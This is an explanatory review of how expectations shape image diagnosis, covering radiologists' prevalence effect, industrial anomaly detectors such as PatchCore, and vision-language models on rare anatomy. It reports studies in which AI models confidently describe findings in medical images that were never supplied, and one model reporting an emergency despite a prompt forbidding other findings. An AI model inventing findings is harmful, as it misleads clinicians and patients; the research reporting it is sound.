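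In cancer screening, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm. To allow for this, the observer adds ln(harm of a false alarm/harm of a miss)/d′ to the criterion. If a miss is 49 times as harmful, this term cancels the effect of a 2% prevalence and brings the criterion back to 1. A high miss rate may therefore reflect either a sensible criterion for the harms involved or one that gives too little weight to misses. Unlike a classifier, whose threshold stays where the developer set it, people adjust their criterion as their expectations change.

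Low expectations can also lead people to stop searching sooner. In *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* (Fanshawe, 2015), the searcher updates the probability that a target is present as the search goes on. If the searcher has covered a proportion s of the image and found nothing, this probability is

(1 − s) × prevalence / (1 − s × prevalence)

The formula assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the image and that the searcher recognises it when they reach it. At 50% prevalence, searching half the image without finding a target lowers the probability that one is present to 33%, which may justify continuing. At 10% prevalence, the same search lowers it to about 5%.

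Fanshawe applied this to two experiments by Reed and colleagues. In each, 22 experienced radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. The researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal X-rays, depending on the condition. On the normal X-rays, average viewing time rose with the stated number, from 10.3 to 17.1 seconds in one experiment and from 8.5 to 18.3 seconds in the other. Fanshawe calculated that these times fit a rule of stopping once the probability of a lesion falls to just under 20%. Under this rule, the radiologists would have searched about half of each normal X-ray when they expected few abnormalities, and nearly all of it when they expected many.

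Those proportions also assume that radiologists search at a constant speed. The viewing times show directly that expectations changed how long the radiologists looked, but looking longer does not necessarily make a diagnosis more accurate. Radiologists might spend the extra seconds re-examining areas they had already judged correctly.

### How much the prevalence effect matters in practice

Testing the effect on radiologists is difficult because cancer is so rare in screening that an experiment would need thousands of images. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) avoided this problem by adding 100 test mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. The added cases raised the share of images with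 cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the 14 later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower during normal work (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the 50 cancers were on mammograms that a radiologist had read as normal one or two years before screening detected the disease. A classifier trained on the original reports would have learned to treat those images as normal.

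The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would make the result more striking. But normal work may involve interruptions and time pressure.

The error rates allow a rough check of whether only the criterion changed. Under the usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions, they imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 during normal work. If the radiologists had only raised their criterion, enough to miss 30% of the cancers, their false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. Poorer discrimination may therefore explain some of the additional misses, although with only 50 images of each kind the difference could be due to chance. The figures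 also show that radiologists do not treat the two errors as equally bad. At 1% prevalence, an observer with a d′ of 1.4 who treated them equally would miss more than 99% of cancers, rather than 30%.

Wolfe suggests that perhaps half of the errors in screening are due to low prevalence. That estimate assumes that prevalence explains nearly all of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory. He also reports similar results for specialists who read cervical smears and for newly trained airport screeners, which makes some effect likely.

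These findings are compatible with an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003), in which prevalence did not change the AUROC of trainee and fully qualified radiologists reading chest images. A radiologist can rank images equally well when disease is rare and still report fewer of them as abnormal. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion.

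Radiologists can also resist the effect when they know the rare target is the dangerous one. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, showed ten radiologists and ten untrained people single CT images of lungs for at most a second each. Half the images contained a lesion. A bulla (an air pocket that is usually harmless on its own) appeared in 40% of the images, a hazy nodule (sometimes an early cancer) in 8%, and a definite cancer in 2%.

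| Lesion | Share of images | Missed by radiologists | Missed by untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Hazy nodule | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, harmless lesion most often. The untrained people's miss rates rose as the lesions became rarer, but those differences were not statistically significant. Giving more weight to a missed cancer would lead radiologists to report cancer on weaker evidence, which could explain their pattern. But the task was much easier than screening, because the lesions were fairly large and differed in shade, and the radiologists could expect some kind of lesion in half the images. The experiment shows that knowing a lesion is serious can offset its rarity among other lesions, but it did not test whether this holds when nearly every image is normal.

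Experts and non-experts may respond to prevalence in opposite ways. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) asked doctors and medical students to judge sets of 50 hip X-rays, without telling them how many showed a fracture. One set contained 40 fractures and the other 10. The experts (radiologists, orthopaedic specialists and emergency doctors) missed 20% of fractures in the first set and 24% in the second. The non-experts missed 28% and 25%. Neither group's ability to tell fractured hips from intact ones changed much, but when fractures were rarer, the experts became less willing to report one and the non-experts became more willing. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that non-experts would rely more on their beliefs about the experiment. A person who assumes that a test must contain plenty of fractures might well start reporting doubtful ones.

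This result is weak. The difference between the groups' responses was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's change was significant on its own. The two sets shared only five fracture images, so the particular X-rays may have affected the groups differently. Fractures also appeared in 20% of the "rare" set, a far higher rate than that of cancer in screening.

Wolfe's group has tried to reduce the prevalence effect, mostly with baggage X-rays, and most of its methods failed. One that helped was a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback, just before people searched for rare ones. Wolfe reports some evidence that this also works for airport screeners, but as of 2016 his group had not tried it on radiologists. Fanshawe cites evidence that adding artificial targets to the normal flow of images can also help. In his model, people then search more of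 each image because they expect to find more targets. This probably also causes more false alarms, so the method best suits tasks in which a miss is the more serious error.

### When a patient's history changes the reading

Expectations can also lead experts to see a disease that is not there. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* (Alexander, Yazdanie and colleagues, 2021) describes the Mach band, a light or dark line that the visual system adds along the border between areas of different brightness. On a dental X-ray, it can look like a fractured root. In an experiment covered by the review, dental students often made this mistake. Dentists with at least three years' experience tended to make it only when they received a history that made a fracture plausible, such as a sports injury.

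The dentists may have been right to take the injury into account. Suppose that a dark line is twice as likely to appear on an X-ray with a fracture as on one without. If 2% of ordinary patients and 40% of those with a recent injury have a fracture, the line raises the probability to about 4% in the first group and 57% in the second. It would then be reasonable to report a fracture only in the injured patient, even though the X-rays look the same. But the history may also make the line look more like a fracture. The dentist would then count the injury twice, like the doctor who raised a classifier's pneumonia estimate for a patient on a ward. We can't tell from the diagnosis alone whether the dentist counted the injury once or twice, because the dentist reports a fracture either way.

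## Does learning only what is normal solve the problem in factory inspection?

Most production lines make few defects, so factories have many photographs of good parts and few of faulty ones. Nobody can list in advance every way a part might crack, bend or get dirty, either. Many inspection systems therefore learn only from good parts (one-class training) and flag any part that differs enough from them. Such a system can flag ink on a metal nut even if nobody anticipated ink. It detects defects by the same unfamiliarity that causes errors in an ordinary classifier. The alternative is often human inspectors, who suffer from fatigue and limited attention, as *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) notes. One-class training depends on good parts continuing to look like those in the training photographs.

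### How PatchCore inspects a part

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which later studies still use as a baseline. PatchCore uses a network already trained on everyday photographs, without training it further. The network divides each photograph of a good part into small patches and computes a list of features for each one. These features come from the network's middle layers, because the last layers lose fine detail and are specialised for everyday objects. PatchCore also averages each patch's features with those of its immediate neighbours, so that small changes in position matter less.

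In the version of PatchCore described in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 784 patches, each with its own list of features. 200 to 300 photographs therefore give about 200,000 lists, many of them nearly identical. PatchCore keeps a small selection, chosen so that every discarded list is similar to one it keeps. When Roth and colleagues kept only 1%, inspection time fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds per image, and accuracy hardly changed.

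To inspect a new part, the program finds the nearest stored patch for each new patch, much as the nearest-neighbour detector did for whole images. The part's score is the largest of these distances:

anomaly score(x) = maximum, over all patches of x, of the distance to the nearest stored patch

Taking the maximum makes the score sensitive to small defects. Suppose ordinary patches have a distance of 1 and a scratch covers three patches, each with a distance of 10. The average over 784 patches rises only to 1.03, but the maximum rises to 10. PatchCore also increases the score if the nearest stored patch is itself unusual. Taking the maximum also means that a single odd but harmless patch can trigger a false alarm.

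### Near-perfect scores and a harder test

The standard test for such systems was MVTec AD, published by MVTec Software in 2019. According to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023), it has 3,629 training images, all of good products, and 1,725 test images. The products include screws, pills and leather, and *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) reports 73 kinds of defect. PatchCore reached an average AUROC of 99.1%, and a combination of three networks reached 99.6%.

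At its best threshold, PatchCore misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 test images. But Roth and colleagues chose that threshold using the correct answers for the test images, which a factory without examples of defects could not do. The photographs were also unusually uniform. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced their backgrounds with random textures, and the scores of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

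By 2025, the leading methods often differed by less than one percentage point on the older benchmarks. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder set of more than 8,000 images from eight inspection tasks, including transparent and overlapping objects and extremely small defects. The leading methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well a method marks the defective areas without marking normal ones. One test set uses the regular lighting and another, according to MVTec, shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so comparing results on the two gives a fairly direct measure of how lighting affects performance.

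Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, made that comparison for their 2026 competition entry and for earlier methods. They used F1 scores, which combine the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the method marks. A perfect score is 100%.

| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
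| Best entry from 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore did almost as badly under regular lighting, so lighting cannot be the main reason for its low score. The 3.7% is an F1 score, which depends on a good threshold and accurate marking of each defect, while the earlier 99.1% measured only how well PatchCore ranked whole images, so the two figures don't show a fall in performance. Changed lighting nearly halved EfficientAD's score, and *SuperAD* (2025) reports a 51.1% drop in AU-PRO for another method, MSFlow. The best recent methods lost only two or three points, but they still marked many defects poorly under both lighting conditions.

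The average also hides large differences between products. SuperADD's score on rice rose slightly under varied lighting, but its score on metal cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) measured the effects of different lighting conditions separately for two versions of INP-Former, the method behind the strongest 2025 entries. Underexposure lowered the AUROC for whole images by 2.6 and 4.0 points, while overexposure raised it by about one point. Under one unusual lighting condition, used only for glass vials, whole-image AUROC rose by 6.7 and 12.0 points while AU-PRO fell by 8.9 and 13.2. The models were better at ranking defective vials above good ones under this lighting, but worse at marking the defects. They may have been responding to something other than the defect, but one product and one training run aren't enough to tell.

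Some faults produce no unusual patch. If a vial is empty, for example, each patch of its photograph may still resemble part of a normal one. Roming and colleagues report that SuperADD, which also compares patches with stored ones, often fails to detect that something is missing, as in empty vials or wall plugs with pieces broken off.

Learning what is normal is also harder when normal items vary a lot. *Kaputt* (2025) took methods that had excelled on MVTec AD and tested them on a collection with many different items in different poses, and few undamaged examples of each. None exceeded an AUROC of 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

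### Why a new lamp can look like a scratch

A distance measures how much a patch has changed, but the inspector needs to know whether the change matters. Suppose two numbers describe each patch, and the stored patch for one area of a metal part has a brightness of 50 and a roughness of 10.

| New patch | Brightness | Roughness | Distance from stored patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good part, usual lamp | 51 | 10 | 1 |
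| Scratched part, usual lamp | 46 | 13 | 5 |
| Good part, dimmer lamp | 42 | 10 | 8 |

With a threshold of 4, the system catches the scratch but also rejects every good part under the dimmer lamp. Raising the threshold to 9 stops the false alarms, but the system then misses the scratch.

The factory could instead store patches from good parts at every brightness from 42 to 50. The good part under the dimmer lamp would then have a distance of zero. But the scratched patch would also be closer to a stored patch, one with a brightness of 46 and a roughness of 10. Its distance would fall from 5 to 3, which is below the threshold of 4, so the system would miss the scratch. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch it again but leave less room for ordinary variation between good parts.

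Real detectors make the same kind of error. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that RD4AD, an established detector, tended to mark the entire object or background as defective when test images had altered brightness and contrast.

In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effects of lighting and defects overlap in a real network that uses 768 features per patch. They altered the lighting and backgrounds of normal photographs and found the 32 directions in which the features changed most. They then measured how much of the difference between test patches and the detector's expected values lay along those directions. If defects changed the features in other ways, the share would be much lower in defective patches than in normal ones. On AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft-engine blade photographs, it was 42.0%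 in defective patches and 42.1% in normal patches, compared with about 4% for 32 random directions. The direction of a change therefore does not distinguish a defect from a difference in lighting.

### When better photographs hide defects

A harmless change can also make a detector miss defects that it used to catch. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* with a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which compares a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of good products. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people around him. The detector had an average F1 of 0.92 on five MVTec AD products, this time for classifying whole images. When the researchers traced its scores back to the pixels, most of each score came from the real defect, but some came from fine-grained variation in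 the background.

They then changed the program that shrinks photographs before inspection. The original program kept single pixels and discarded those between them. The new one blended neighbouring pixels, which gives a smoother and generally better image. The detector's F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Smoother images can lower every score, letting defective parts pass. Suppose the score is the squared difference between a new photograph and a stored one, the fine grain in each photograph adds 10, and a defect adds 5. A good part scores 20 and a defective one 25, so a threshold of 22 separates them. If a software change smooths away the grain in new photographs, the scores fall to 10 and 15, and both parts pass. Resetting the threshold with new photographs of good parts would solve this simplified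 case, if someone knew the software had changed.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of the detectors more than the data. Networks trained with labels learn to filter out much of this fine detail, but training only on good parts provides no information about which details matter, so more photographs of good parts would not necessarily help. Blurring every image before inspection raised the F1 score under the new conditions to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. The test covered only five products, however, and blurring could hide very fine scratches on others.

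The problem extends beyond these two methods. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every detector tested relied on irrelevant cues in at least some cases. Different detectors relied on different cues, and combining the detectors reduced the problem.

### Detectors built to tolerate changed conditions

SuperADD randomly makes photographs of good parts up to 20% brighter or darker before storing their features. This may partly explain why its performance drops only slightly under varied lighting, though it also uses a newer and larger network than its predecessor. Roth and colleagues deliberately avoided such changes in PatchCore because an engineer has to know which ones are harmless for each product. A darker patch may be harmless on sheet metal but indicate a burn on another material.

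Cao and colleagues instead remove the 32 directions that respond to lighting and background from every comparison. In the lamp example, this means ignoring brightness, so the good part under the dimmer lamp has a distance of 0 instead of 8, and the scratch has a distance of 3 instead of 5. Although this discards some evidence of defects, it shrinks the differences in normal and defective patches by similar proportions, so the contrast between them changes by less than 5% on AeBAD-S. To mark where a defect is, the method keeps the quarter of the 32 directions that vary most from patch to patch, because a scratch affects only a few patches while a new lamp affects the whole image.

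AeBAD-S tests changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. *SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore scored an AUROC of 71.0% on it, compared with 99.1% on MVTec AD, but cautions that the gap also reflects different products and defects. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), which also tries to separate changed conditions from defects, reports about 73%. Cao and colleagues report 91.0% for their own method, a large improvement if independent tests confirm it, and competitive results on the older benchmarks.

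An AUROC of 91% may still be too low for a production line. If scores follow bell curves, as is usually assumed, a detector that rejects 5% of good parts would catch about 96% of defective parts at an AUROC of 99.1%, 60% at 91%, and 19% at 71%. Defects are also far more common in AeBAD-S than they would be in a factory, appearing in 1,149 of its 1,639 test images. If 10 parts in 10,000 were defective, the detector with an AUROC of 91% would catch six of them and reject about 500 good parts.

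A factory that changes a lamp can photograph good parts under the new light and rebuild the stored collection. This takes fairly little work with PatchCore, which needs no further training and matched earlier methods on MVTec AD with about 50 photographs per product. Collecting images of a rare disease from a new hospital is much harder. Rebuilding helps less when a lamp dims gradually, because nobody may notice the change until false alarms increase or defective parts reach customers.

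## Do large general models report what is in the image or what is typical?

Factory inspection systems and diagnostic classifiers learn from fairly narrow collections of images, while vision-language models (VLMs), such as GPT-5 and Gemini, learn from text and pictures drawn from much of the internet. A VLM answers questions about an image in text. One part converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model combines these with the words of the question to produce an answer piece by piece. Because the answer doesn't have to come from a fixed list of classes, a VLM could in principle report a disease that no developer anticipated. If broad data and large models are enough to prevent failures on unfamiliar images, VLMs should avoid those failures.

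### Questions about unusual anatomy

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 vision-language models on AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark that pairs each of 100 images of rare anatomy with an image of typical anatomy. The rare variants include extra fingers or toes (1 in 800 to 2,700 births), kidneys fused at their lower ends (about 1 in 500 people) and organs arranged in mirror image (about 1 in 10,000). The images include photographs, X-rays, ultrasound and MRI scans.

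The 34 questions are simple, for example how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on. They require little medical knowledge, so a wrong answer is unlikely to reflect a lack of training on disease. For every atypical image, the correct answer differs from the one that would be correct for most people's bodies.

The models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions and averaged 91.2% on typical anatomy and 83.0% on atypical anatomy.

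| | Typical images | Atypical images | Gap (percentage points) | Relative loss | Atypical images given the typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 | 9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 | 45% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 26.3 | 39% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 | 51% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 6.9 | 16% | 41.2% |
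| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 69.9% | 33.0% | 36.9 | 53% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 55.1 | 68% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 69.0 | 79% | 76.0% |

The relative loss is the gap between a model's accuracy on typical and atypical images, divided by its accuracy on typical images. GPT-5's accuracy was 36 percentage points lower on atypical images, a relative loss of 45%. It still had the highest accuracy on atypical images of all 25 models, although it scored zero on 16 of the 34 variants. Gemma 3 4B had the smallest gap, but only because it also got more than half of the typical images wrong.

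A program that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would get nearly every typical image right and every atypical one wrong, averaging about 50%. The 25 models also averaged about 50% over the two halves, compared with 62% for GPT-5 and 87% for the students. The models did not always give the textbook answer, or they would have scored higher on typical anatomy. But using the images gave the average model no net advantage over such a program.

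When the models got an atypical image wrong, they gave the answer that fits typical anatomy 41% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On questions with only two possible answers, any error on an atypical image has to be the typical answer, which accounts for some of these errors. Counting questions are better evidence because a model could give many different wrong numbers. The models answered "five" for 74% of the images with extra fingers and "two" for 96% of the images with a single fused kidney. The students made far fewer mistakes, but about 69% of their mistakes on atypical images were also typical answers.

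The comparison may somewhat overstate how much better the students did, because anyone who works through 200 such images will notice that many are odd and start to look for oddities. A model can't do this if it receives each question separately. This is unlikely to explain a 39-point difference on questions as easy as counting fingers.

### Larger models, warnings and more reasoning

To test the effect of size, Mayer and colleagues compared five versions of one model, Qwen3-VL. Its accuracy on atypical anatomy was 25.0% with 2 billion weights and 25.9% with 235 billion. They conclude that size alone does not solve the problem. Their results for other model families, however, are more mixed:

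| Family | Versions, from smallest to largest | Typical images | Atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B, 30B, 235B | 71%, 73%, 83%, 78%, 78% | 25%, 23%, 27%, 22%, 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 44%, 68% | 37%, 24% |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | 63%, 67% | 29%, 41% |
| GPT-5 | Nano, Mini, full | 69%, 81%, 80% | 27%, 32%, 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash Lite, Flash, Pro | 87%, 90%, 81% | 18%, 25%, 40% |
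| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet | 75%, 81% | 26%, 26% |

In three of the six families, the largest version did 12 to 22 points better on atypical anatomy than the smallest. The developers of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude do not publish the sizes of those models, and larger versions may also differ from smaller ones in training. The Qwen versions span a narrower range than their total sizes suggest, because the largest uses only 22 billion of its weights at a time. Scale may help, but no model in the study did nearly as well as the students.

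Models show a smaller gap of the same kind on everyday photographs. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested five families of vision model on scenes where objects appear without the things that usually surround them. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower on these atypical scenes than on typical ones. Using a larger network reduced one object detector's gap from 9.5 to 5.4 points. Every family still had a gap, including models trained on about two billion images.

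Mayer and colleagues also tried warning the models in the prompt that an image might show a rare case. This raised accuracy on atypical anatomy by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points in the other. The gains may not reflect better perception, since a warning makes an unusual answer more likely whatever the image shows. For this reason, *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a benchmark of pictures that defy common sense, excludes questions that hint at an anomaly.

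Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference to GPT-5's score on atypical anatomy, which was 42.9%, 43.9% and 43.0% at the low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its score on typical anatomy rose from 78.9% to 84.9%. Providing one typical and one atypical worked example did not close the gap between typical and atypical anatomy either.

When the prompt allowed "Unsure", the models chose it on average for only 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones, so it would have been useless for deciding which images to refer to a person. When asked directly whether the image showed anything atypical, most models answered yes even for the majority of typical images. Some of those answers may have been correct, because some "typical" images may have contained other abnormalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 99 of the 100 atypical images, but its explanation named the relevant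 variant in only about a third of them.

### Weak evidence or strong expectations

A typical answer can be the rational one when the evidence is weak. Suppose one hand in 1,000 has six fingers, and a network extracts so little detail from a photograph that its evidence favours six over five by a factor of only five. The odds of six are then 5 to 999, so "five" is the better answer. If a prompt instead sets the initial odds of six at 9 to 1, equally weak evidence from an ordinary hand would reduce them only to 1.8 to 1, and the network would answer "six". Someone who can count the fingers has strong enough evidence to override either expectation.

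Mayer and colleagues ran a similar test. They told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, supplied an atypical answer, and asked for a different one only if the image gave direct evidence for it. On typical images, where this hint was false, accuracy fell from 80% to 42% for GPT-5, from 81% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 67% to 57% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5's accuracy on atypical images rose to 95%, but there the prompt contained the correct answer. This suggests that the evidence these models took from the images was often too weak to overrule a suggestion. The students did not receive the false hints, so we don't know how well they would have resisted them. A patient's history can also mislead human experts, as it did the dentists who reported a fractured root.

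Part of the weakness seems to arise before the model puts its answer into words. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to draw a box around each item instead of stating a number, it drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones. Mayer and colleagues also report that typical and atypical images produce similar internal features in two other models. That evidence is weaker because they compared the smallest distance between a typical and an atypical image with the median distance between typical images, and a minimum is usually smaller than a median.

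Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, examined how much weight, or attention, eight medical VLMs give to each part of an image. They used about 28,000 questions that require looking at a marked organ or lesion. All eight models focused less well on the relevant region in medical images than in everyday photographs. This fits the idea that these models extract too little from medical images, although attention weights are only an indirect sign of what influences an answer.

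The expected answer also depends on the question. In a small exploratory test on 70 of the images, Mayer and colleagues asked the models to choose between two actions. One question was whether one resuscitation team would be enough for a delivery when the scan might show twins. The pattern reversed, with GPT-5 right on 88.6% of atypical images and only 22.9% of typical ones, because the models tended to choose the more cautious action. GPT-5 averaged 56%, while a program that always chose the cautious action would average 50%.

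### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A VLM can also describe an image when there isn't one. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, across 20 subject areas. They sent the questions without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a non-existent chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke in a non-existent brain scan.

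Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models flagged the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces used in the study, but adding a line stating that one file was attached largely removed this advantage. A hospital system might well add such a line automatically, even when the upload has failed.

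The invented findings were often serious. For each of five kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times, with a prompt that falsely mentioned an attachment. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often, and melanoma and heart attack were among the diseases it named most. The answers a VLM typically gives therefore need not match what is typical of patients. People tend to publish and ask about medical images that show something notable.

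The study also casts doubt on the benchmarks developers use to show that their models understand images. On six of these, four leading models retained an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. This ratio can mislead because it counts correct guesses. All the VQA-RAD questions in the study have yes-or-no answers, so a model that scores 70% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them would "retain" 71% of its accuracy. The prompts for several benchmarks also required the model to choose an option, so a model could notice that the image was missing and still guess correctly.

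The accuracies are easier to interpret. Those below for tests without images come from the paper's counts of correct answers on two benchmarks, one of medical questions and one of microscopy questions. Both benchmarks offer up to five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%.

| Model | Medical, with images | Medical, without | Microscopy, with images | Microscopy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
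| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 63.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 68.8% | 32.1% |

All three models did much better than chance without the images, so the questions must contain clues to the answers. The images also helped, adding about 40 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on the medical questions, more than its score without them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that every model's score without images was higher than its gain from adding them on every benchmark.

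Asadi and colleagues then trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading VLM and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had trained on questions from the same source. Its success shows that many answers can be predicted from the benchmark's wording and structure, much as an X-ray classifier can predict a diagnosis from a hospital's corner mark.

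Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The lower score understates how much the model gets from images. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the method also deletes many questions that were answered correctly by luck. The remaining questions are disproportionately ones on which the typical answer is wrong, like the atypical half of the anatomy benchmark. The method is better suited to comparing models, which is how Asadi and colleagues recommend using it.

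Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* notes that the study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. It also quotes Hongye Zeng, a UCLA researcher who was not involved, calling for tests of whether a model is using the image or only the clinical text around it. A simple step would be to publish each score alongside the model's score without images. A stronger test is to pair images that need different answers to the same question, as Mayer and colleagues did, because no single expected answer can be right for both.

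### Why training favours the expected answer

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training penalty. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has a higher average penalty than the best one that uses them, and that the gap equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. The gap is tiny when the question nearly determines the answer.

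Counting fingers is an extreme case. If 999 hands in 1,000 have five fingers, a model that ignores the image and gives "five" a probability of 0.999 has an average penalty of about 0.008, compared with zero for a model that counts perfectly. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, the penalty for ignoring the image is 0.69, nearly 90 times as large. Training therefore encourages use of the image far more for the yes-or-no question. Adding more images in the same proportions leaves this imbalance unchanged, but adding images of rare anatomy would reduce it. Mayer and colleagues recommend research on that approach but did not test it.

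Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so models are never penalized for answering confidently when the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten openly available models on such cases. They paired the same question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind, and a wrong image from another field, and trained the models to decline all but the first. Over 15 training runs, the share of mirages on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining failures were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, which in a hospital could mean another patient's chest X-ray. The training also made models decline some valid images; across four runs of one model, the share declined ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. The models learned to check whether an image suits the question, which is a different skill from counting correctly when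 the image shows six fingers.

### Findings that nobody asked about

A model may also omit something that it can report when asked. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, adapted the experiment in which radiologists overlooked a gorilla in a chest scan. He placed a yellow star or a faint disc over one lung in chest images. He then gave four models each image twice, asking them once to count the pairs of ribs and once to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial.

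Shin began with 12 images but later found that they included two pairs of duplicates, a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. This left eight distinct chest X-rays. The table shows how often each model reported the object on those X-rays, with 16 pictures for each object.

| Model | Star, counting ribs | Star, open description | Disc, counting ribs | Disc, open description |
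|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 94% | 81% | 100% |

The open instruction asks for artificial objects, so it works rather like the checklist that helped radiologists find a breast tumour. It also led GPT-4o to report an artificial object in 36% of its responses to images without one, but false alarms at that rate cannot account for a rise from 0% to 94%.

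Shin found larger omissions in text-only cases. Each of the 64 cases described a lung nodule and an emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Sonnet in 48% and Haiku in 53%. All four mentioned the emergency in nearly every case when he asked for all significant findings, and in none when he told them to report only the nodule.

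He tested three stronger models on 24 of the written cases, but not on images. GPT-5's responses never mentioned the emergency when the request concerned the nodule, although only nine of its responses to the ordinary work-up request were usable in the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the emergency in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83–96%. Opus still reported it in 96% of cases when the prompt forbade any other finding or safety warning.

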